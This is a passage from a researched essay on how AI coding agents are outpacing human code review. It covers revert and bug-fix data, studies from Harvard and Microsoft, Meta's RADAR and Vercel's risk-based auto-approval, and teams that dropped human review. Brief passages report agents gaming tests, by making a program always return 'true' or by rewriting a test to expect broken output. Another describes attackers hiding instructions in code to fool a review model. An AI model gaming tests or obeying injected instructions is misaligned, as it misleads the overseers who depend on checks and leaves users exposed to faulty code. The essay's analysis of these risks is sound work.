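The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. If thinner review had let many more faults through, that share might have risen. In the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. These findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues argue.

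The lower share of reverts is much weaker evidence that quality held up. Each developer still opened about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, and the share fell only because pull requests per developer rose faster, 1.8-fold. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and fewer people are in a position to notice when fewer people read the code. If the shop's refunds come out a cent short, nobody reverts the change until a customer complains.

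A team may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the one that caused it, especially if later changes depend on the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, more than the overall rate. The extra fixes may have repaired older faults that developers finally had time for, or new ones that agents introduced. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker to tell which.

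Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, saw a similar pattern in an analysis it published with OpenAI. Companies that used AI heavily had a higher share of bug fixes among their pull requests but no comparable rise in reverts. Jellyfish took the revert figures as a sign that AI was not causing major quality problems. It acknowledged that the higher share of bug fixes might mean more bugs, more repair work or both.

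Some faults take longer than two weeks to appear, as the one behind Microsoft's November outage did. Other problems may never lead to a revert, such as code that works but that nobody can safely change two years later. To learn whether reduced review is harming it, a company would have to trace each outage and serious bug back to the change that caused it, then check whether a person had read that change.

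### Other companies' reviews got slower

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, have used Jellyfish's data to study many more companies. The first of several editions of their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant increase in the number of features they shipped. The November 14, 2026 edition, described in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. It uses differences in when firms adopted AI coding agents to compare them before and after adoption.

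An edition with data to March 2026 received more press coverage, including TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). The estimated effects of adopting agents were larger in the November edition.

| Change after a firm adopted coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
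|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time in review | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Completed work items | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

In the earlier edition, the average time to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. In the later edition, changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5 percent longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 22.7 percent less labor on coding and 43.4 percent more on review.

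That 43 percent rise in labor is larger than the 35.7 percent rise in pull requests, yet the queues got longer, so each change must have needed more work. Infobae reports that the share of changes human reviewers returned for corrections nearly doubled after firms adopted agents. This is one reason for the extra work, because a returned change joins the queue a second time. For example, if reviewers used to return 10 of every 100 changes once, they had 110 reviews to do. With 136 changes and a return rate of 20 percent, they would have about 163, an increase of 48 percent, so they would fall behind even with 43 percent more labor.

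Reviewers need to know the code, which limits how widely a firm can share out reviews. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, compared with the 17.2 percent expected under random assignment. Firms are therefore closer to having ten separate review queues than one shared queue. New reviewers add little capacity until they have learned part of the system.

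Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff, a software consultant and writer, had argued that most teams facing large amounts of AI-written code would approve it without reading it. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper and now says review works as a safeguard even when there is a lot of code to review. He attributes most of the gap between the 35.7 percent rise in pull requests and the 13.7 percent rise in finished work to reviewers catching faults and sending the code back.

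This is plausible, but some of the gap could have other causes, such as testing, waiting for a decision about what to build, or developers splitting the same work into more pull requests. Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others, and that the paper counts bug reports, not outages. One engineer among the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages from AI-generated code, after which the company required senior approval for all such code. That resembles the rule Amazon denied introducing.

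### Why review thinned at one company and slowed at others

The most likely reason is how much the number of changes grew. It rose to 3.1 times its earlier level at the customer support company and 1.36 times at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data. The company had 1.5 times as many reviewers by the end, and the typical firm spent 1.43 times as much labor on review. These measures are not identical, but they suggest that people responded on a similar scale. A firm can handle a 36 percent increase by moving some developers from writing to reviewing and accepting longer waits. A firm whose volume triples would need to move far more of them, or its backlog would keep growing, as the ten-reviewer example shows.

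The company also expanded its use of AI reviewers, which commented on or approved 84 percent of its pull requests. In Chen and Stratton's data to March 2026, 80 percent of firms used some AI review system, but AI agents took part in only 10.8 percent of pull requests and wrote 23 percent of review comments. Many firms had adopted AI review without changing how they reviewed most of their code.

The productivity target may also have contributed, because a reviewer who delays a colleague's pull request also holds down the number that management is watching. He and colleagues found little change in output at the date of the mandate, and no sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. They did not test whether the target made reviewers more lenient.

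The two studies may contrast partly because of what they measured. Average comments per pull request rose at the customer support company too, even as the share of pull requests with any human comment fell by almost half. Woodruff's account of the Harvard paper gives no figure for the share of changes that nobody read. If that share rose, the time to approval would show little of the rise, because it is measured only for changes that somebody approved.

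Faros, which sells tools for measuring software teams, has found both slower reviews and more unreviewed changes under heavy AI use. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that in Faros's 2025 data, review time rose 91 percent and bugs 9 percent in teams that used AI heavily. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear, it just changed its address* summarizes the company's 2026 figures, which cover 22,000 developers. Under heavy AI use, median review time rose 441 percent, and 31 percent more pull requests merged with no human review. Faros sells a remedy for the problem it measures. The 31 percent figure also doesn't show whether people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. If the total number merged grew by more than 31 percent, the share they reviewed went up.

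Organizations that build AI are probably closer to the customer support company than to the typical firm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in public code from such organizations, output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for the "fleet operators" who run many agents. Comments per line would fall even if reviewers worked as before, because a reviewer who makes two remarks on a change will usually not make six on one three times as long. The decline shows that attention has not kept up with the amount of code, but not that reviewers have become careless. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

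### More code than software

The Harvard results suggest that much of the extra code never becomes finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at each stage of production. They combined public activity by more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. After developers adopted agents that worked alongside them, they wrote 741 percent more lines of code and opened 65 percent more pull requests, but published only 20 percent more releases. After they also adopted agents that work on their own, the total increase was 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases.

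The economists explain the shrinking gains by a weak link. If a product needs both code and human judgment, a large increase in code is of little use without more judgment. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two would work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output Y depends on code X and human effort H as follows:

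Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while people do the same amount of work raises output by 21 percent. The 741 percent increase, which multiplies the code by 8.4, raises output by 26 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by hardly any more. The exact limit depends on the weights, and the economists' own model has several stages. But with an elasticity this low, output has a limit whatever the weights, so beyond some point extra code adds almost nothing unless people can do more of the remaining work.

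That remaining work includes review, which the study does not measure separately, as well as deciding which features are worth having and when to publish a release. A release can also contain more than it used to, so 20 percent more releases might mean more than 20 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. In those markets, customers' attention may be scarcer than reviewers'. The study covers public code and leaves out the internal business software that many of Jellyfish's customers write.

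### Easing the load without hiding it

Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4 percent. A simulation so far ahead depends heavily on its assumptions, but the gap gives executives a strong reason to demand faster review. Woodruff worries about how they will get it. A team can make smaller changes and write better tests, or it can let software approve more changes automatically. Both shorten the time to approval, and management may not learn for months which changes no person understood.

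In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher in Stockholm, argues for removing people from the review queue. He claims that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, and that requiring a person to review agents' work neither assures quality nor keeps up with the volume. The figures from the customer support company support his claim about mandatory human review, since a silent approval from someone with twice as many changes to handle gives little assurance. They support his claim about agents less well, because a flat revert rate is too crude a measure to show that the AI reviewers replaced what people used to catch.

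Code review also trains future reviewers, because developers learn a part of the program by reading changes to it. If people stop reading a shop's payment code for a year, the shop will have fewer employees who can judge a change to it when a payment fails, even if an AI reviewer has kept up with the daily checking.

Another way to restore the balance is to accept fewer changes. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who writes about AI coding tools, argues that when one stage of production becomes much faster, a team has to limit what enters it. His example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it does not yet trust and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while. Woodruff suggests that authors generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review their own generated code before asking a colleague to. Near full capacity, even a modest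 cut in arrivals greatly reduces delays. In the example of ten reviewers with separate queues, reducing arrivals from 57 to 48 a day would cut the average time a change takes to get through review from more than three days to less than one. But a company that has promised its investors more output from AI will find it hard to ask for fewer changes.

A company can at least measure review as closely as it measures output. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside the target for merged pull requests, and monitoring which code people no longer read. The customer support company met its goal, but its measure covered only the doubling and not the change in who was reviewing.

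Counting reviews does not show that anybody understood the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing that directly, by sampling. Independent auditors would choose a finished piece of work, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. The auditors would expect them to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but not to explain inner workings of a model that nobody in the industry could explain. If the group failed, it would have to stop work on that piece and any release that depended on it until it could explain the work. A group that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

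The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate, and it gives an organization something like a licensing board's power over a team. Because auditors examine only a sample, their work does not have to grow with the number of changes, and the prospect of being questioned could make people read more carefully. The paper proposes such audits for leading AI companies but reports no trial of them. It cites an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more often. Companies would have to choose the sample well, since an audit of a few large projects could miss a small, unread change to the code that issues refunds.

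## How organizations decide which changes no person needs to read

At many companies, changes merge unread because reviewers have fallen behind. Nobody chose that outcome, as the software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). Some companies have instead written rules for which changes may skip human review, and software applies the rules to each change. Meta has described its system in the most detail.

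### How a change gets through Meta's system

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year, the number of significant lines per merged change rose 105.9 percent and the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent, so each developer produced about three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80 percent of the growth to AI agents. Over the same year, reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

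Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), where a diff is Meta's name for a proposed change. RADAR first sorts changes by author. Some come from programs that make the same mechanical edit in many files, such as replacing an outdated function call. Engineers approve each program once, much as managers approve a standard change in advance, and its edits then skip the AI review. If a language model writes the edits, each must pass the later stages separately, because the model may write something different each time.

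A third group of changes comes from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER follows runbooks, stored instructions for recurring tasks such as deleting unused code or repairing broken tests. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

Under RADAR, a person must always review changes to open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting. The shop's sales-tax correction would probably go to a person because of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules.

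A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live system. RADAR compares this risk score with a limit that depends on the source of the change. Runbooks with a strong safety record can use RADAR for changes in the safest 50 percent, while other runbooks and AI bots are limited to the safest 20 percent. Groups within Meta may set their own limits. One group has set its limit for bots so loosely that the score hardly matters, so the AI reviewer does most of the screening.

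That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky kinds. Removing unused code, adding log messages and adding tests count as safe. Logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risky, and a single risky part sends the whole change to a person. For a change to skip human review, the model must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when it gives an 8, so the threshold is a cautious setting with no known error rate.

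Automated checks also have to pass. An approved change from a bot then waits for a set time and merges unless a person rejects it first. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so people probably look at few of them in time to object.

Changes written by people go through a stricter version of this process. By default, only the safest 5 percent qualify. The author must hold a suitable job or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must also belong to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. If the change passes, the author may merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. Changes that meet further criteria need no human review. Authors can always wait for a reviewer instead.

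### Permission earned by a task

Meta admits RACER's runbooks to this system individually, based on each one's results over the previous 60 days. A runbook must have merged enough changes to be judged on, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive code.

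Each runbook also has a daily limit, between 10 and 2,000 changes. The limit matters because a runbook with a clean record may still cause incidents. If a runbook merges 10 changes a day for 60 days and none of the 600 causes an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would mean one incident every 20 days at 10 changes a day, and ten incidents a day at 2,000. Meta sensibly starts runbooks on low limits and raises the limits only for runbooks with established records.

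A runbook's permission resembles a license because it has to be earned, it covers only certain work, and Meta can revoke it. Its scope is stricter than that of an engineer's license, which leaves holders to judge their own competence. The permission is also based on the runbook's actual results instead of an examination and references.

But Meta grants the permission to itself. It gains from faster merging, and it also decides what counts as an incident and how many reverts are too many. As with commit rights, no public authority hears complaints. Revoking a runbook's permission only stops further harm, whereas an engineer whose permission is revoked can also lose their livelihood.

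The 60 days, like any agent's record, prove little once a new model is writing the code. Adams and colleagues do not say whether replacing the model behind RACER restarts the count. A company copying this design should restart the count when it changes models, or at least return every runbook to its lowest daily limit.

### What Meta's results can't show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

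RADAR picks the safest changes and leaves the rest to people, so these figures do not show that it reviews code as well as they do. In the paper's illustration of the risk score, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes might catch 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of changes would then include the remaining 40 percent of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. That gap would exist even if people reviewed both groups equally well. RADAR also excludes whole areas of code and any change its AI reviewer finds risky, which would widen the gap.

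The rates are also based on all 535,290 reviewed changes, including about 203,600 that RADAR did not merge. If none of those ever merged, the rate among the merged changes would be about 1.6 times as high, but incidents would still be about 30 times rarer than among other changes.

Meta had experts examine the incidents. According to a footnote, they deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught them either. This is more direct evidence, but the experts knew how each case had ended and had to imagine how a colleague would have read the code beforehand.

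Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that some failures are repaired without being recorded as incidents. They also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent and found no loss of safety. RADAR then approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes, but they give no earlier rate and report no statistical test.

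The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100 percent. The figure probably means that changes reviewed by people took three or four times as long. Time spent in review fell by a more believable 35 percent.

Meta merges enough code to find out whether human review still helps once RADAR has approved a change. It could send a random half of the approved changes to human reviewers, record the faults they find, and compare incidents between the two halves.

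### Comparing changes of similar risk

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the web-hosting company's marketing site, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. A language model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security or stored data are high risk and need a person's review. Changes to styling, documentation or tests are low risk, and an agent approves them. Any pull request that touches 100 or more files is high risk regardless of the model's label, and certain parts of the code always need their designated owner's review.

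Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labeled changes without affecting them, while the team spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions. In the second, developers could see the labels and report mistakes. In the third, the labels determined which changes needed a reviewer. Vercel had agreed beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against the system.

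During the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review, and developers reverted none. Another 513 got a review that was no longer required, and developers reverted two. Vercel concluded that skipping review had made no measurable difference. If two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 pull requests, both would be in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Vercel can claim only that the revert rate without review is probably below 0.6 percent.

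Developers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they had doubts about. In 70 percent of these voluntary reviews, the reviewer wrote no comments, so the comparison is mostly between changes with no review and changes reviewed without comment. That comparison is still relevant because, before the experiment, over half of approvals came without a comment and colleagues gave 18 percent of approvals within five minutes. Vercel has shown that dropping a weak check did little harm, but it has not shown that a careful reading would have found no problems.

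The better evidence for Vercel's approach is that reviewers got to risky changes sooner and raised security concerns about them more often. The time before a person first looked at a large, high-risk change fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. Some of that rise may have come from the agent, which had begun posting warnings on these changes about what to look for. The system did not reduce rubber-stamping, which stayed at about 12 percent of high-risk changes. The one release that caused an incident and had to be rolled back contained a change that the model had marked high risk and a person had then approved.

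Other companies report similar results from weaker comparisons. Intercom is probably the company that He and colleagues studied, since it sells customer support software and set a goal of doubling productivity in a year. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive more than 93 percent of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and that more than 19 percent merge on an AI's approval alone. People reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written ones. The few human-written changes are probably unusual, which weakens the comparison.

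Joey Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI approvals at Customer.io, which makes messaging software. The time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Having no incidents in 500 changes is still consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.6 percent.

### Which kinds of change count as safe

Every design of this kind depends on sorting changes correctly, and companies disagree about two common kinds. Meta's AI reviewer and Vercel's model both treat refactoring as low risk. Julien Danjou, in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, would let a refactoring merge after a spot check if the tests pass. (Danjou runs Mergify, which sells software for automating merges.) But in Rahman and colleagues' survey, when an AI had written the change, reviewers' willingness to rely on tests dropped most for refactoring.

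The reviewers have some reason for caution. Suppose an agent tidies a small rounding function that the online shop keeps in a file of general tools. The pull request is ten lines long, is labeled a refactoring and does not mention payments. If the checkout and refund code both use that function, a mistake in it could change what thousands of customers pay. A rule that protects the payment files would not catch the change, because the agent did not edit those files.

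Changes to tests are the other disputed kind. Vercel counts them as low risk. Meta accepts added tests as safe but excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents do not alter the testing machinery unsupervised. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than the code, because an agent that breaks something may rewrite the test to expect the broken result. Meta's distinction is useful because a new test can at worst be useless or mistaken, while an edited one may remove protection that the program used to have.

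The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. InfoQ (2026) reports that Rewind, a backup provider, found that a pull request's line count had almost nothing to do with its risk, and now labels risk separately. Intercom's AI reviewer refuses large changes because people can understand and undo small ones more easily. Like Meta's daily limits, this rule restricts how much can go wrong at once.

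The sorting software also makes mistakes. Vercel's model labels 93 percent of changes that affect data integrity, and 92 percent of those that affect security, as high risk. Roughly one in 13 such changes would therefore merge unread unless one of the fixed rules caught it. An outsider could also try to fool the model by hiding instructions in the code. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves changes by unfamiliar authors, and limits the model to choosing a label. An attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labeled low risk, so Vercel is too optimistic when it says the worst result of a successful attack would be the approval of one low-risk change.

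A company can avoid this danger by using the same kind of score only to guide reviewers' attention. Uber estimates the effect of each change and encourages reviewers to take extra care with risky ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry. Anthropic's commercial review tool comments on pull requests but neither approves nor blocks them, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. With this approach, a wrong score misdirects a reviewer but doesn't remove the review, though people still have just as many changes to review.

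### Review after merging and limits on submissions

Organizations can also shorten the wait by moving the review to after the merge. Meta lets some authors merge a change first and have a colleague read it afterwards, so somebody else still learns what it does. But the reviewer cannot keep a fault out of the shared codebase, and undoing the change gets harder as others build on it. Reviewers also have less reason to hurry when nobody is waiting for them. Adams and colleagues do not report how soon the deferred reviews took place or what they found.

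A reader of the programmer Kent Beck's newsletter suggested a stricter version, in which anyone could merge changes but the company could release only those that somebody had reviewed. Developers could merge without waiting for one another, and no unread code would reach customers. But changes would still have to wait for review before release, and one unreviewed change could hold up every later change that depended on it.

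Engineers at Rootly, whose software helps companies manage outages, told InfoQ that the real review happens during a staged rollout, first to the team, then to a handful of customers, then to 10 percent and finally to everyone. They consider a change's "blast radius", meaning how much would break if it failed, rather than its length. Staged releases suit features that a team can switch off quickly, but they are weaker against faults that appear late or that a team cannot undo.

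Limiting submissions keeps the queue short. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) began letting projects cap the number of pull requests an outsider may have open at once. An author who reaches the cap has to close one, or get it merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, the company plans to let projects exempt people automatically, for example if they have already had a pull request merged in that project. Outsiders would then gain freedom based on past results, as runbooks do at Meta, but one merged change is a far weaker record than 60 days of results.

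Unlike RADAR, the cap makes the author choose. An outsider whose agent can produce 50 pull requests has to decide which few are worth a maintainer's time. Companies could apply the same limit to their own developers, but most are asking them for more changes.

### Teams that stopped requiring human review

A few teams require no human review for any change. At OpenAI, three engineers began building an internal product in August 2025 without writing any code by hand. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the company's Codex agent had opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. According to Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), people may review these changes but don't have to, and the team has handed almost all review to agents. The agent that wrote a change asks other agents to review it and revises the code until they approve it.

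To read everything, each engineer would have had to get through more than 2,300 lines a day, on top of deciding what to build. The million lines were spread over 1,500 pull requests, an average of nearly 670 lines each, and each engineer's share was about 3.5 pull requests a day.

The team replaced reading code with rules that software can check. Programs reject code that breaks the product's fixed structure or exceeds a size limit, and the error message includes repair instructions for the agent. Agents can also start their own copy of the product, use it as a customer would and inspect its logs. The team puts few obstacles in the way of merging and often reruns a test that fails intermittently instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo writes that this "would be irresponsible in a low-throughput environment" but is often right where fixes take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of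 work.

That reasoning depends on the product. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and a few outside testers used this one, so a mistake was unlikely to cost strangers money. A fix is also easy only if somebody notices the fault before it does damage. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had copied from one part of the program to another, and later gave that work to agents too. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the program's design will hold together over several years.

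One team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems, forbids people to write or review code, according to Justin McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). The team soon found that tests alone were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by having the program always return "true". The team now describes complete tasks that a user might carry out and often stores these descriptions outside the codebase, so that the agent cannot edit them or tailor its code to them. A language model estimates how often the results would satisfy a user.

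The team built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of these trials an hour. The method improves on letting an agent write its own tests, but McCarthy publishes no figures for failures in use, so there is no evidence yet that it is safe enough for a security product.

Osmani describes a third case, Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone and merges about 40 pull requests a day, mostly without reading them. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated gate checks the result. Chen understands the purpose of every change, and no colleagues depend on reviews to follow the work. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for one developer with few users but dangerous for a team that serves many.

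### The argument over dropping human review

The case for having people read fewer changes rests partly on the weakness of ordinary review. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft finding that reviews seldom catch deep logic errors, and estimates that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on review. He argues that agents' code makes the problem worse, because it looks right and its errors show up only under systematic analysis. He proposes having independent agents review the code and giving people a summary of what the agents agreed on.

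Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to answer. This is close to what Vercel does, despite his claim that human review has become redundant. The harder disagreement is over whether agents can replace people in reviewing the many ordinary features and bug fixes. Monperrus argues that they can, relying heavily on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which measure whether agents can write a fix, not whether they notice somebody else's mistake. He leaves comparing agents with human reviewers to future research, and concedes that until someone does so, claims either way "rest on proxy evidence".

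Ronacher made the opposite case, that the slowness of review is useful, in a July 2026 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it, ask questions and perhaps consult another team. Ronacher accepts that much of this delay was waste, but he wrote that "this friction synchronizes people" because some of it helped developers share their understanding of the program and find out whether they still agreed about it.

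If a change to the rounding function needs approval from the shop's refunds developer, she learns about it before it merges. If it merges without her, she may first hear of it from a customer. A review queue also keeps a program from changing faster than its developers can follow, so a long queue may mean that the team is trying to change too much.

Slow review provides these benefits only if people read the code, and the records from Vercel and the customer support company show that they often don't. Requiring approval for every change can use up the attention reviewers need to read carefully. Both sides would accept that nobody needs to discuss a corrected spelling mistake, so the dispute is about which other changes can skip discussion and who decides.

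Osmani suggests deciding how much review a change needs by considering what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. Risk scores such as Meta's measure only the first. A change to the structure of the shop's refund code might be very unlikely to cause an incident this month, but three developers may need to understand it for the next five years. A company could account for this by requiring a person to read any change to the central parts of a program, whatever its risk score.

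### What each design gives up

| Design | What the organization gives up |
|---|---|
| Low-risk changes merge unread, as at Meta and Vercel | A named approver for those changes, and some of the team's familiarity with routine code |
| A colleague reviews after the merge | The chance to stop a fault before others build on it |
| A staged release replaces review | Protection for the first customers, and against faults that appear late |
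| Authors may submit only a few changes at a time | Some useful work, and some of the speed that agents offer |
| No change needs a human reader | Any assurance that a person understands a given part of the program |

*Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, by a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client team that now needs only an AI's approval to merge. The developer had valued reviews as a way to learn unfamiliar parts of the system and see how colleagues solved problems, and was sad to lose some of that. Monperrus replies that an agent can explain any file on request, and more patiently than a busy colleague. But review also shows people changes they would never have thought to ask about.

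Adams and colleagues say the tradeoff between speed and shared knowledge currently favors RADAR, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review. Deleting unused code, for example, teaches a reviewer little. They expect the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change. To replace the lost learning, Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, proposes that junior and senior developers work with an agent together, and that teams regularly read agent-written code as a group to understand it, not to find bugs. These sessions take time, so a company that counts every hour saved on review as a gain is unlikely to hold them.

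The need for a named approver is easier to overlook because nobody misses one until something fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules reverse the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulations are not prepared for this. Monperrus answers that automated tests already block releases without a named person behind each result. The comparison is incomplete, because passing tests has not usually been enough to get a change approved.

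Intercom keeps a person responsible in another way, by requiring whoever ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to undo it, even if an AI approved it. Intercom also consulted its auditors before expanding the system, and it records every AI approval along with the comments and test results. Auditors can then see why a change merged, and Intercom can tell a customer harmed by it which engineer was watching. Meta similarly requires an on-call rotation for human authors, but its published criteria for runbooks are based on the task's record and don't require an engineer to watch what the changes do.
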